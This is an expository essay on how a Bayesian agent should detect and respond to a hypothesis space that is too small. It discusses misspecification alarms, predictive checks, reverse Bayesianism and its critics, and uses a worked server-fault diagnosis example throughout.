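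(1/n) × log₂ P(H | x₁…xₙ) → −(h(H) − h_min)

Credence in every hypothesis except the closest ones therefore shrinks exponentially. The speed depends only on the gap between hypotheses (0.63 bits per peak in the example), not on h_min, so the agent can become just as confident in a terrible hypothesis as in a nearly perfect one.

A false hypothesis can still be good enough. Shalizi proves that h_min limits how far the agent's forecasts of the next observation can eventually be from the truth. In one of his examples, a source produces 0s and 1s, with the 1s always in blocks of even length. Each model the agent considers predicts the next digit from a fixed number of earlier ones. All of these models are false, because a block of 1s can be longer than any fixed number of digits, but some come as close to the truth as you like, and the agent's forecasts approach the best possible. So the agent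 needs to know how badly its best hypothesis fits, not just whether it is false.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, add that the closest hypothesis in this sense may still be wrong about the quantity the agent cares about. They also explain why the agent can't discover the problem by consulting its own credences. By a theorem of Joseph Doob's, a Bayesian agent is certain in advance, under mild conditions, that it will converge on the truth, and it is just as certain when its hypothesis space excludes the truth.

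### Data that were impossible, or merely unlikely

The clearest alarm is an observation to which every hypothesis gives probability 0. Conditionalization would then require dividing by 0. Game theorists fill the gap with a *conditional probability system*, which specifies credences for every possible piece of evidence, including evidence of probability 0. Whenever A is part of B and B is part of C, the credences must satisfy

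P(A | C) = P(A | B) × P(B | C)

Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, prove that this amounts to keeping an ordered list of fallback beliefs. The agent takes the first belief on the list that gives the evidence a positive probability and conditionalizes it on the evidence. In their example, someone is certain that a coin will land heads or tails. Their first fallback is that it lands on an edge, and their second is that it lands on one of two marked spots. If they learn that the coin did not land on a face, they become certain that it landed on an edge.

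If every hypothesis gives an observation zero probability, and the agent has recorded the observation correctly, then its hypothesis space is too small. But this rarely happens, because a hypothesis that allows for noise gives almost everything some small probability. For example, sixteen restarts are very improbable given a memory fault, but not impossible.

Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposes a rule that also reacts to improbable data. The agent has several theories, each a full set of credences, a "prior over priors" that gives each theory a weight, and a threshold ε.

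1. Adopt the theory with the largest weight.
2. When data arrive, find the probability that the adopted theory gave them.
3. If that probability is above ε, conditionalize as usual.
4. Otherwise, multiply each theory's weight by the probability it gave the data. Adopt the theory with the largest product and conditionalize it.

Suppose the agent gives weight 0.9 to a "component" theory and 0.1 to a power fault. Within the component theory, its credence is 0.8 in the disk fault and 0.2 in the memory fault. One restart has probability 0.024 under the component theory and 0.64 under the power fault. If ε is 0.05, the agent rejects the component theory and switches entirely to the power fault, because 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064 is greater than 0.9 × 0.024 = 0.0216. If ε is 0.01, it keeps the component theory and ends with credence 2/3 in the disk fault and 1/3 in the memory fault. An ordinary Bayesian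 would use both theories throughout, and its credence in the power fault would rise from 0.1 to 0.75.

Ortoleva gives the example of an investor whose economic model made a financial crisis very unlikely, and who questions the model when one happens. Working with one theory at a time can make sense if the others take a lot of work to estimate. Ortoleva's rule follows from standard axioms of choice plus one that forbids circular reactions. For example, if learning A makes an agent sure of B, learning B makes it sure of C, and learning C makes it sure of A, then its preferences must be the same in all three cases.

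With ε = 0, the agent drops its theory only after seeing data to which the theory gave zero probability. Dominiak and colleagues show that ordered lists are a special case of this version, but that it can also give different results. Suppose the theories about faces, edges and marked spots have weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the edge theory gives probability 7/8 to the coin's thicker edge and 1/8 to a worn one. The agent learns that the coin landed neither on a face nor on the thicker edge. With an ordered list, it moves to the edge theory and concludes that the coin landed on the worn edge. Under Ortoleva's rule, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave the evidence. The edge theory scores 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24 and the marked-spots theory scores 1/6 × 1 = 1/6, so the agent adopts the marked-spots theory.

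The rule has two weaknesses as a test for a missing hypothesis. It only helps the agent choose among theories it could already conceive of, so an agent with no alternative theory can use it only as a signal to start searching. The signal also depends on how finely the agent describes the data. Even at the true rate of 64%, the exact sequence of 16 restarts and 9 quiet peaks has a probability of about 8 in 100 million. An agent that applied a fixed threshold to its whole record would eventually reject every theory, including the true one.

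Schipper extends the rule so that becoming aware of a new idea, like seeing surprising data, can be enough for an agent to dismiss its prior. An engineer's remark about power supplies could then make the diagnostic agent reconsider its whole model.

### Checking the model's predictions

Gelman and Shalizi recommend *posterior predictive checks*, which compare a summary of the real data with the same summary of simulated data. Suppose the server has restarted in three of the first five peaks, which brings the agent's credence in a memory fault to 0.88. The agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current credences, simulates five peaks under it and counts the restarts. Only about 1 in 1,800 simulations produces three or more restarts. After five peaks, the check therefore shows that none of the agent's hypotheses predicts the data well, while its credences show only that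 a memory fault is more likely than a disk fault.

An agent can check whether its hypothesis space is too small without having a rival hypothesis. Around 1900, physicists knew from Mercury's orbit and other evidence that Newtonian physics was in serious difficulty, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. The statistician Mark Schervish objected that if you are willing to consider models outside your space, you should add them and conditionalize. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list all the models that might be right. Their reply seems decisive for an agent that has no candidate to add yet.

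A failed check can also suggest what to add. Gelman and the political scientist Gary King studied how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in US state legislatures. They first made the usual assumption that redistricting shifts the bias by a constant amount, so that the lines relating bias before to bias after are parallel for states with and without redistricting. A graph showed that the line for states without redistricting was much steeper. When they let the slopes differ, they found instead that the main effect of redistricting was to reduce bias, whichever party the bias had favored. In a study of voting and income, graphs showed where a model fit poorly, which led Gelman's team to let the effect of income vary by state. They then found that rich and poor voters differed far more in Mississippi than in Connecticut.

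People looked at those graphs and decided what to change. An unattended agent needs to choose its summaries in advance, and one that only counts restarts won't notice that they all happen at noon. It also needs to know how often to expect false alarms. In a classical test, an alarm set at 5% goes off in 5% of cases when the model is true, but posterior predictive checks don't generally have this property. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (Gelman, 2014), Greenland, an epidemiologist, regards this as a defect. Gelman sees it as a feature because he wants to explore how a model fails, not reject models at a fixed rate. Greenland's worry carries more weight for an agent that has to act on the alarm by itself.

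### When the agent's own actions hide the error

All of these alarms depend on the data the agent sees, which its actions partly determine. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) model an agent that is unsure which causal model is true. A causal model is a set of equations that determine each variable from others. Some variables depend on outside conditions, which vary randomly from period to period in a way the agent understands.

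In each period the agent sets some variables and observes others. It discards every causal model that could not have produced the observation and conditionalizes on the rest. If none of the models it believed in survives, a conditional probability system supplies new credences. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value, counting both the immediate payoff and the later benefit of what it expects to learn.

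An agent is in a *steady state* when its action is the best one given its beliefs, and the results of that action leave those beliefs unchanged. If nothing is random and the true model is among those the system covers, the agent always reaches a steady state, because there are finitely many models and each change of belief rules out at least one. But the steady state may rest on a false model, as two examples show.

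In the first example, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He believes that people will hunt the snakes and the cobra population will fall from 1 to 0. Each unit of snakes lowers his payoff by 2 and paying the bounty lowers it by 1, so he expects −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people also breed cobras to collect the money, so the cobra population rises to 2 and his payoff is −5. This result had probability 0 under his model, so he adopts the true model and withdraws the bounty.

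The other example is a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, just as this false model predicts, so the tribe never changes its mind, and no threshold or predictive check would help. Only skipping the ritual would reveal the error, but the tribe is certain that skipping it would reduce the payoff from 9 to 0.

The governor recovers because Halpern and colleagues put the true model into his conditional probability system. They interpret his beliefs after "impossible" data as the analyst's description of how he will react, not as something he has in mind beforehand. Their model therefore explains when an agent gives up its beliefs but not how it thinks of better ones.

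Randomness can prevent the agent from settling at all. In a third example, an agent chooses between "left" and "right" and considers two models. One model gives left a 75% chance of paying 1 and right a 50% chance, and the other reverses these odds. Both actions actually pay 1 half the time. If the agent keeps choosing right, the results match the model that favors left, so it switches. The same then happens with left, and the agent alternates forever. Every result is possible under both models, so the agent never sees data that would rule either out. A predictive check would still reveal the problem, because whichever action the agent currently favors has a long-run success rate of 50%, not the predicted 75%.

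To give an agent a reason to test beliefs it is certain of, Halpern and colleagues introduce an *introspective* agent, which suspects that its list of models is incomplete. Like the agent in Karni and Vierø's work, it puts a value on something it can't describe. For each action a, ξ(a) is its estimate of the chance of an unforeseeable result, and v\* is its guess at the total value of such a discovery. The value of the action is

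V(a) = ξ(a) × v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected payoff now + δ × expected value of continuing)

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next period. The agent revises ξ after each observation.

Suppose the ritual is worth 9 a day to the tribe, which has δ = 0.9, expects no surprise from performing it and puts the chance of a surprise from skipping it at 0.1. Performing the ritual forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Skipping it once and then resuming is worth 0.1 × v\* + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 90) = 0.1 × v\* + 72.9, so the tribe tries skipping only if v\* is above 171. If the ritual were worth only 2 a day, the threshold would be 38. With v\* = 100, the tribe would therefore experiment if the ritual were worth 2 a day but not if it were worth 9. As Halpern and colleagues note, this agent explores the unknown only when its known options are poor. An agent with good known options can stay wrong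 indefinitely, and the model includes no method for estimating ξ or v\*.

### Expanding when questions stop helping

*BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) describes a language-model agent that has a different way to tell that its hypothesis space is too small. The agent questions a user before answering an unclear request. If a patient complains of headaches, the language model proposes several dimensions that would narrow down the answer, such as the trigger pattern, with the values acute, chronic and episodic. A state is a choice of one value for each dimension. The language model labels values and possible answers as likely, neutral or unlikely, and ordinary code turns the labels into probabilities and conditionalizes on the user's answers. BALAR then asks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most.

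It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, which is 0 when one state has all the credence and highest when the credence is spread evenly. Its target is the entropy of a belief that gives 1 − α to one state and divides α equally among the rest. BALAR enlarges its set of states when it runs out of questions, or when

current entropy − target entropy > λ × I × (T − t)

Here I is the expected information gain from the best remaining question, T − t is the number of rounds left, and λ adjusts how readily BALAR expands its hypothesis space. With five dimensions of three values each, there are 243 states, and α = 0.1 gives a target entropy of 1.26 bits. Suppose the current entropy is 6 bits, the best question has an expected gain of 0.3 bits, and λ = 1. With ten rounds left, further questions should yield at most 3 of the 4.74 bits needed to reach the target, so BALAR expands. With twenty rounds left,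 they could yield up to 6 bits, so it keeps asking questions.

In the step that Echarghaoui and colleagues call "expansion", the language model reads the conversation so far and proposes a new dimension, with a probability for each of its values. The code multiplies each old state's credence by those probabilities, and the model writes new questions. This step is a refinement rather than an expansion, because it splits each old state into finer ones whose credences add up to the old state's credence.

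Echarghaoui and colleagues tested BALAR on 100 detective cases, 100 puzzles about strange situations and 140 medical cases, with at most 25 questions per case. Using the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, BALAR beat the best rival method by a relative 14.6%, 38.5% and 30.5%, respectively. It was right on 73.6% of the medical cases, compared with 83.6% when the model received all the patient's information at the start. Those figures use BALAR's best settings for each test. When the researchers chose settings on half the cases and tested on the other half, BALAR led in four of six comparisons across two language models.

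In a further test on the medical cases, with a limit of ten questions, BALAR's accuracy was 67.9% with the expansion step and 58.6% without it. The standard errors are about 4 points each, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Turning expansion off also left BALAR with only its ten original questions, so some of the benefit may have come from better questions rather than the larger set of states.

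BALAR's criterion can detect that an agent is stuck, but not that it is confidently wrong. If an agent has credence 0.99998 in a memory fault, its beliefs have almost no entropy left, so it would stop and give that answer. It would also need a predictive check to detect that the answer is wrong.

### False alarms and missed ones

A more sensitive alarm catches more missing hypotheses but also goes off more often when nothing is missing. Suppose a memory fault causes restarts in 4% of load peaks, and an unmodeled power fault, milder than the one above, causes them in 10%. The agent counts restarts over 25 peaks.

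| The alarm goes off at | False alarms when it is a memory fault | Missed power faults |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more restarts | 26% | 27% |
| 4 or more restarts | 1.7% | 76% |
| 6 or more restarts | 0.04% | 97% |

More data ease the trade-off between the two kinds of error. Over 250 peaks, an alarm at 17 restarts keeps both below 5%. But Gelman and Shalizi point out that enough data will expose some flaw in any model. An agent with a long record should therefore react only to misfits large enough to affect its decisions.

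The right sensitivity for the alarm also depends on what the agent does when the alarm goes off. Dropping a good model does a lot of harm if it happens often. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) shows that an agent that rarely abandons its model after a failed test is exposed only to "small" Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Looking for new hypotheses while keeping the old credences takes only time and computing power. The diagnostic agent could therefore start looking after two restarts and wait for much stronger evidence before it stops acting on its old model.

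## Should beliefs about the old possibilities keep their ratios?

The diagnostic agent has credence 2/3 in a disk fault and 1/3 in a memory fault, so it must lower at least one of those credences to give the power fault any. The best-known rule is *reverse Bayesianism*, which preserves the ratios between the old credences. Economists have derived the rule from axioms about choice, and it works well when the new possibility is just another rival to the old ones. But philosophers have found cases in which a reasonable person would break it, and each proposed repair handles only some of those cases.

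### The rule for expansion and refinement

Let P stand for the agent's credences before its awareness grows and P⁺ for its credences afterwards. If A and B are old possibilities that exclude each other and had credences above 0, then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

If the power fault gets 1/4, the other two faults share the remaining 3/4. The rule divides this two to one, giving 1/2 to the disk and 1/4 to the memory. In general, giving credence x to a new rival multiplies each old credence by 1 − x. The rule doesn't determine x.

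In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so keeping their ratios means keeping their credences. For example, if either fault may be intermittent or permanent, the agent could give 1/2 to an intermittent disk fault and 1/6 to each of the other three combinations, which leaves the total for the disk fault at 2/3 and the total for the other fault at 1/3.

The rule gets its name from running conditionalization backwards. If an agent with credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 learned that the power supply was sound, its two remaining credences would return to 2/3 and 1/3. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, quotes the philosopher Richard Bradley, who argues for such conservatism on the grounds that finding your categories were too coarse gives you no reason to change your opinion about those coarse categories.

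### Deriving the rule from choices

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive the rule from an agent's preferences. As in their later work on medications, a state specifies the outcome of every available action, so two repairs that can each work or fail give four states. A new outcome, such as loss of data, expands this set by adding five states, while a new action, such as replacing the power supply, refines it by splitting each of the four states in two. Reaching an unknown continent was a new outcome, which Columbus could not have listed before his voyage. Enrico Fermi's nuclear chain reaction was a new action, a way to produce electricity and explosions, which people already knew.

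Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximizes expected utility both before and after the discovery. They then connect its old and new preferences with two axioms:

- Invariant risk preferences: the agent ranks lotteries with known odds and familiar prizes in the same order as before.
- Awareness consistency: if two bets pay the same in every new state, the agent ranks them as it did when it knew only the old states.

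For new actions, a similar axiom replaces awareness consistency and links each old state to the set of finer states that it splits into.

In the simplest version of the argument, the states are the possible faults. Before the agent thinks of the power fault, it is indifferent between a bet worth 1 if the disk is at fault and a bet worth 2 if the memory is, because 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2. After it thinks of the power fault, both bets pay nothing if the power supply is at fault. By awareness consistency, the agent is still indifferent, so P⁺(disk) × 1 = P⁺(memory) × 2, and the ratio is still two to one. Invariant risk preferences ensure that the second prize is still worth twice as much as the first. Otherwise, a change in the agent's tastes could hide a change in its credences.

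The axiom about lotteries is unnecessary for new outcomes because awareness consistency already implies it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in a second paper called *Reverse Bayesianism*, credit this result to Dominiak and Tserenjigmid. Suppose one bet gives lottery p in every old state, another gives lottery q there, and both pay the same in the new states. Awareness consistency preserves the agent's ranking of the two bets, and that ranking depends only on whether the agent prefers p or q, so its preference between the lotteries can't have changed. Anyone who doubts the rule therefore has to doubt awareness consistency.

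The rule doesn't depend on expected utility either. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, derive it from weaker axioms, which imply only that the agent's choices among bets reflect a probability distribution.

Karni and Vierø also extend the rule to possibilities that the agent had considered but given credence 0. They have in mind discoveries such as the cause of yellow fever. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realizing that the mosquitoes breeding in the water spread the disease. When the agent learns that a link like this is possible, it shifts credence to it proportionally from the other states. Conditionalization can't do this because it never raises a credence of 0.

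These derivations show what following the rule commits an agent to, but not that the agent should follow it. If thinking of power faults could reasonably raise the agent's credence in a memory fault relative to a disk fault, its ranking of the two bets should change too. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible in Karni and Vierø's setting, where newly discovered outcomes create states that exclude all the old ones, but they deny that it holds for everything an agent has credences about.

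### Discoveries that rule out old possibilities

The original theorem assumes that every old state remains possible. Karni and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2020, using the example of an injured athlete who is considering a painkiller. At first, the athlete is certain of being ready to compete within a year with or without the drug, and believes the drug would raise the chance of being ready next month from zero to one half. Then the athlete learns that the drug is highly addictive, and that anyone who takes it will miss next month's competition and may never compete again. The discovery adds a new outcome and eliminates the state in which the drug gets the athlete ready within a month.

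Under the revised axiom, only old states that survive the discovery keep their ratios. In the athlete's case only one survives, so there is no ratio to preserve. The rule would still constrain an agent that had assigned probability 1/2 to a disk fault, 1/4 to a memory fault and 1/4 to overheating, and then thought of the power fault while learning that overheating was impossible. The disk fault would have to remain twice as likely as the memory fault.

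The agent could also add the new states first and then eliminate old ones by conditionalizing. The final credences can be the same, but Karni and colleagues point out that the timing matters if the agent has to make a decision between the two steps. An athlete who has added "never compete again" but hasn't yet ruled out competing next month might still take the drug. After ruling that out, the athlete would see that the drug can only do harm.

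Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, use a similar restriction in a model of contracts. The party offering the contracts doesn't know the other side's costs and may become aware of cost levels it had not considered. When it does, its credences keep their ratios only among the levels it can't rule out.

Karni and colleagues justify their revision by saying that evidence can refute or support a hypothesis but never prove it. They therefore let a discovery reduce an old credence to 0 but not change the ratios among the remaining hypotheses. This seems a weak reason for keeping those ratios fixed, because ordinary evidence often changes ratios without refuting anything. For example, a single restart made the memory fault twice as likely relative to the disk fault.

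### Two cases with the same logic and different answers

Mahtani asks you to imagine staying at a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and give credence 1/2 to the landlord and 1/2 to Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, you also give 1/2 to "a tenant is singing". Then it occurs to you that another tenant might live there.

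If "Bob" and "a tenant" have to stay in the same ratio, they must remain equal, which leaves nothing for the other tenant. Applying the rule only to statements that exclude each other doesn't help:

1. "The landlord" and "a tenant" were equal and still cover every possibility, so each stays at 1/2.
2. "The landlord" and "Bob" were also equal, so Bob stays at 1/2 too.
3. The other tenant gets 0.

The natural response is to lower the probabilities of the landlord and Bob equally, for example to 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2. The probability that a tenant is singing then rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

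Now suppose someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You give credence 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to tails. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you also give 1/2 to "lion". Then you realize that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads and tails should clearly each stay at 1/2, and the credence for Stonehenge should come entirely from "lion".

| | Singer in the shower | Coin |
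|---|---|---|
| Old credences | landlord 0.5, Bob (= a tenant) 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion (= tails) 0.5 |
| Reasonable new credences | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 |
| Pair that keeps its ratio | landlord and Bob | heads and tails |

The old credences and the logical relations between the statements are the same in both cases. Any rule that depends only on these will give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in at least one. This is more serious than an exception to one rule.

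The diagnostic agent faces the same choice, and the answer depends on why it gave credence 2/3 to a disk fault and 1/3 to a memory fault. Suppose its repair log lists two-thirds of past failures as "disk" and one-third as "other", and the agent assumed that "other" meant memory. If it now gives credence 1/4 to a power fault, it should take all of that from the memory fault, leaving 2/3 for the disk and 1/12 for the memory. If the log instead recorded twice as many disk faults as memory faults, the agent should keep that ratio and end with 1/2 for the disk and 1/4 for the memory.

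Mahtani explains the difference by people's attitudes toward possibilities they aren't thinking about. Hearing of another tenant would hardly surprise you on your first visit to what looked like communal accommodation, but it would astonish you if Bob and the landlord were close friends whose small flat you knew well. In her view, you already had some attitude toward the other tenant, perhaps even a credence, and it helps determine how your credences should change. This fits the examples but offers little help to an agent that has no such attitude. Mahtani also leaves radically new concepts aside and only sketches how credences would change.

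*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) tries to save reverse Bayesianism by dividing awareness growth into two stages. First, the agent decides which of its new propositions correspond to which old ones. Then it extends its beliefs to the new propositions, keeping the ratios between those it has matched. In the shower case, "Bob" and "a tenant" picked out the same possibility before you thought of the other tenant. Afterwards they pick out different possibilities, and you have to decide which of them matches the old one. If you match the old possibility with "Bob" in this case and with "tails" in the coin case, keeping the ratios gives the right answer in both.

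The agent must now make the difficult decision before applying the rule. Roussos's model leaves the matching to the agent, though he recommends doing it conservatively, keeping any earlier reasoning that the discovery doesn't disturb. This seems to suit the coin example, since your reason for giving heads 1/2 had nothing to do with engravings. Roussos spells out the recommendation only for a special case and calls his proposal partial.

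### When equal credences came from a list

In Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, you wonder about the politics of your friend Jan. With no relevant information, you give a probability of 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. Then you learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks you could reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, because you would have done so had you known about them from the start. You would then consider Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, although you considered the two equally likely before.

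One could object that ordoliberals and classical liberals are subcategories, so they shouldn't count the same as the main categories. Pettigrew replies that political classifications are a poor guide to how common positions are, since getting a position recognized as a main category can itself be a political success. But that is also a reason to doubt giving each category an equal share. If someone then divided conservatives into ten kinds, equal shares would raise their total from 1/4 to 10/13, although you would have learned nothing about how many conservatives there are.

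The example makes a good case that an agent *may* change the ratios when its old credences rested only on the number of items in a list, but it doesn't show that the agent must. It also doesn't apply to credences based on evidence. If the agent's two-to-one ratio comes from hundreds of recorded repairs, learning that memory modules can be either bad or loose gives it no reason to expect more memory faults.

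Pettigrew points out that some Bayesians would avoid the question. They hold that an agent's evidence determines its credences at every moment, so it never needs a rule for turning old credences into new ones. For example, an agent that always adopts the highest-entropy credences its evidence allows would give each of Jan's four possible positions 1/4, without using its old credences of 1/3.

### When a new idea works like evidence

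Steele and Stefánsson give the most general reason to reject the rule. If a new idea bears on the comparison between two old statements, the ratio of their probabilities should change, just as it would after new evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists had views about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, and they became more confident that it doesn't after Einstein introduced special relativity and they accepted it. Evidence also helped persuade them, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the new idea.

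Their everyday example does this better. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for you. Suppose you had credence 0.8 in an affair and 0.2 in friendship, and you now have credence 0.5 in the party. Given a party, your credence in an affair is only 0.1, and given no party, it is still 0.8. Your new credence in an affair is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, so the ratio of affair to friendship falls from 4:1 to 9:11.

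In a third example, refinement changes the ratio between the old possibilities without adding a rival to them. You wonder whether tonight's foreign-language movie will be a thriller or a comedy and give each 0.5. Then you realize that its language may be simple or difficult. You know that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you give 0.8 to simple language. If thrillers make up 70% of movies with simple language and 30% of those with difficult language, your credence in a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

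Steele and Stefánsson consider several ways to defend the rule against these examples. One is to say that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so no old ratio has changed. They reply that this is ad hoc and makes the rule much less interesting. Another is to say that you were reasoning badly before, because you already knew enough about the owner to expect a thriller. They reply that you were missing a link that only the new distinction supplied. In their book they add that discovering a flaw in your old beliefs is hardly a reason to preserve them.

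A defender could also say that you keep the ratios when you first become aware of the party, then change your credences in a separate step. Steele and Stefánsson regard that second step as a spontaneous, unjustified change. Mahtani rejects a version in which the new possibility starts with credence 0, because conditionalization could never raise that credence.

Roussos's matching stage doesn't seem to help here. It is clear enough which old proposition "the movie is a thriller" corresponds to, but its credence relative to "comedy" should still change.

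### Keeping the old credences conditional on the old view

In the party example, one thing did stay the same: given that there was no party, an affair was still four times as likely as friendship. Steele and Stefánsson make this into a principle called *awareness rigidity*. Let T\* be the narrowest statement in the new space that covered everything in the old one. Then for every old statement A,

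P⁺(A | T\*) = P(A)

In the server example, T\* is "the fault is in the disk or the memory". Awareness rigidity allows the agent to change its credence in anything that a power fault would make more or less likely, as long as it would return to its old credences if it learned that the power supply was sound. With the numbers above, the principle fits some of the examples but not others.

| Example | What T\* covers | What awareness rigidity requires | Reasonable answer |
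|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise party | every explanation except a party | affair at 0.8, given T\* | 0.8 |
| Singer | landlord or Bob | Bob at 0.5, given T\* | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 |
| Coin | heads or lion | lion at 0.5, given T\* | 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 |
| Movie | everything | thriller at 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Jan's politics | everything | liberal at 1/3 | 1/2, on Pettigrew's view |

In the movie example, every old possibility splits, so T\* covers the whole new space and awareness rigidity becomes the same as reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject awareness rigidity for refinement. For expansion, they leave open whether a rational agent could violate it, since a new idea might change even the agent's view of how the old possibilities relate.

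They also state when the simple ratio rule does hold, in a principle called *restricted reverse Bayesianism*. It applies to two old statements A and B when awareness rigidity holds for both and the new possibilities don't favor either over the other. An early draft included only the second condition. Mahtani showed that this version handled the singer but failed for the coin. Heads and lion both exclude Stonehenge, so the draft's rule required them to stay equally likely, which lowered heads below 1/2.

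With both conditions in place, the conclusion follows by simple arithmetic in an expansion. The new credence in A is

P⁺(A) = P⁺(T\*) × P(A) + P⁺(new) × P⁺(A | new)

and the same goes for B. If the new possibilities exclude both statements, the last term is 0 for each, and their ratio is P(A)/P(B). If the new possibilities leave A and B in their old ratio, so does the sum. As Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge, this makes the principle a description of when ratios survive and not a norm that could tell an agent what to believe. But it does tell the agent what to check. Before keeping a ratio, it should ask whether the new possibility would favor either side.

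### Separating the idea from the news

People often hear of a possibility and get evidence about it at the same time. Piermont (2019), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, gives the example of a patient with credence 1/2 in disease A and 1/4 each in B and C. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. He can't conditionalize on "A, B or C1" because he never had a credence in it. Under Piermont's rule, *extended Bayesianism*, his new credences must be ones he could have reached in two steps:

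1. He extends his credences to the new distinction without changing any old ones, for example by giving 1/8 each to C1 and C2.
2. He conditionalizes on the evidence. Without C2, the remaining credences add up to 7/8, so A gets 4/7, B gets 2/7 and C1 gets 1/7.

A is still twice as likely as B, but it is now four times as likely as C, up from twice. In general, two old possibilities keep their ratio if the evidence excludes no part of either. If the evidence excludes part of only one, the ratio can shift only in favor of the other. The patient chose the equal split between C1 and C2, and a different split would change the final numbers but not the ratio of A to B.

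The rule works for the coin, because dividing "tails" into lion and Stonehenge leaves heads at 1/2. The singer example is harder. If the other tenant is just a part of "a tenant", your credence in the landlord must stay at 1/2 unless you have also received evidence. Piermont allows the mere existence of a concept to count as evidence. That could explain the change in the movie example too, but then the rule offers very little guidance. When evidence excludes part of every old possibility and confirms none of them completely, extended Bayesianism requires only that credences of 0 stay at 0. Piermont considers this appropriate for a paradigm shift, which changes how the agent sees everything it had considered before. So the rule can permit the reasonable answers in the difficult cases but can't distinguish them from unreasonable ones.

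Separating the two steps is still useful in practice. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) also treats becoming aware of a statement and learning that it is true as two successive updates, the second of which is ordinary conditionalization. Suppose an engineer asks the diagnostic agent about the power supply, a question engineers usually ask after a disk has passed its tests. The question is then evidence against a disk fault, so the probability of a disk fault relative to a memory fault should fall. But this change comes from the evidence the question provides, and the agent can handle it by conditionalizing once it understands the question.

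### Doubts about the old credences

Schipper points out that reverse Bayesianism relies heavily on credences the agent formed when its list of possibilities was incomplete. He considers an agent that isn't sure its own credences are right. The agent gives a probability to each of several sets of credences and, as in Ortoleva's rule, acts on the most probable set.

Suppose the agent has 90% confidence in an even split between disk and memory and 10% confidence in a two-to-one split, so it acts on the even one. Then it realizes that faults can be intermittent or permanent. The ratio rule doesn't say how to divide the old credences, so each split can be extended in more than one way. Schipper's agent considers ten extensions of the even split, numbered n = 1 to 10:

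disk: 1/2 − 1/(2n) intermittent and 1/(2n) permanent, and the same for memory

It considers only one extension of the two-to-one split, such as 3/6 and 1/6 for the disk and 1/6 and 1/6 for the memory. (Schipper's own figures for this extension, 2/4, 1/4, 1/16 and 3/16, give a ratio of three to one, apparently by mistake.)

The ten extensions share the 90% equally, so each gets 9%. The single extension of the two-to-one split gets the full 10% and is now the most probable, so the agent switches to it. An observer would see the ratio of disk to memory go from 1:1 to 2:1, although the agent has applied reverse Bayesianism to each split and to its confidence in them. This can happen however small the agent's initial doubt about the even split is. If the agent has 99% confidence in the even split and there are a hundred ways to extend it, each extension gets 0.99%, while the extension of the two-to-one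 split gets 1%.

Schipper offers this either as a criticism of reverse Bayesianism or as a generalization that lets a transformative idea overturn the agent's old credences. As a criticism it isn't very convincing, because the change depends on the agent acting on a single set of credences and on how many extensions it happens to consider. If it averaged over all the sets, its credence in a disk fault would be 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.52 before and after. As a generalization, it allows the ratios to change, but nothing connects the change to what the new idea is about. It could produce the right answer in the party example only if the agent happened to have a suitable alternative set of credences and to consider a suitable number of extensions.

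### When to keep the ratios

It helps to go back to how the agent arrived at its credences. For any data E,

P(disk | E) / P(memory | E) = [P(E | disk) / P(E | memory)] × [P(disk) / P(memory)]

The power fault doesn't appear in this equation. If the agent started again with the power fault on its list, it would reach the same ratio, provided that adding the fault changed neither the likelihoods nor the ratio of the priors. Keeping the ratios is therefore a sound default for rival explanations that each make their own predictions. It also suits repeated sampling that turns up new kinds, as in Schipper's model, where finding a new kind gives no evidence about which of the old kinds is more common.

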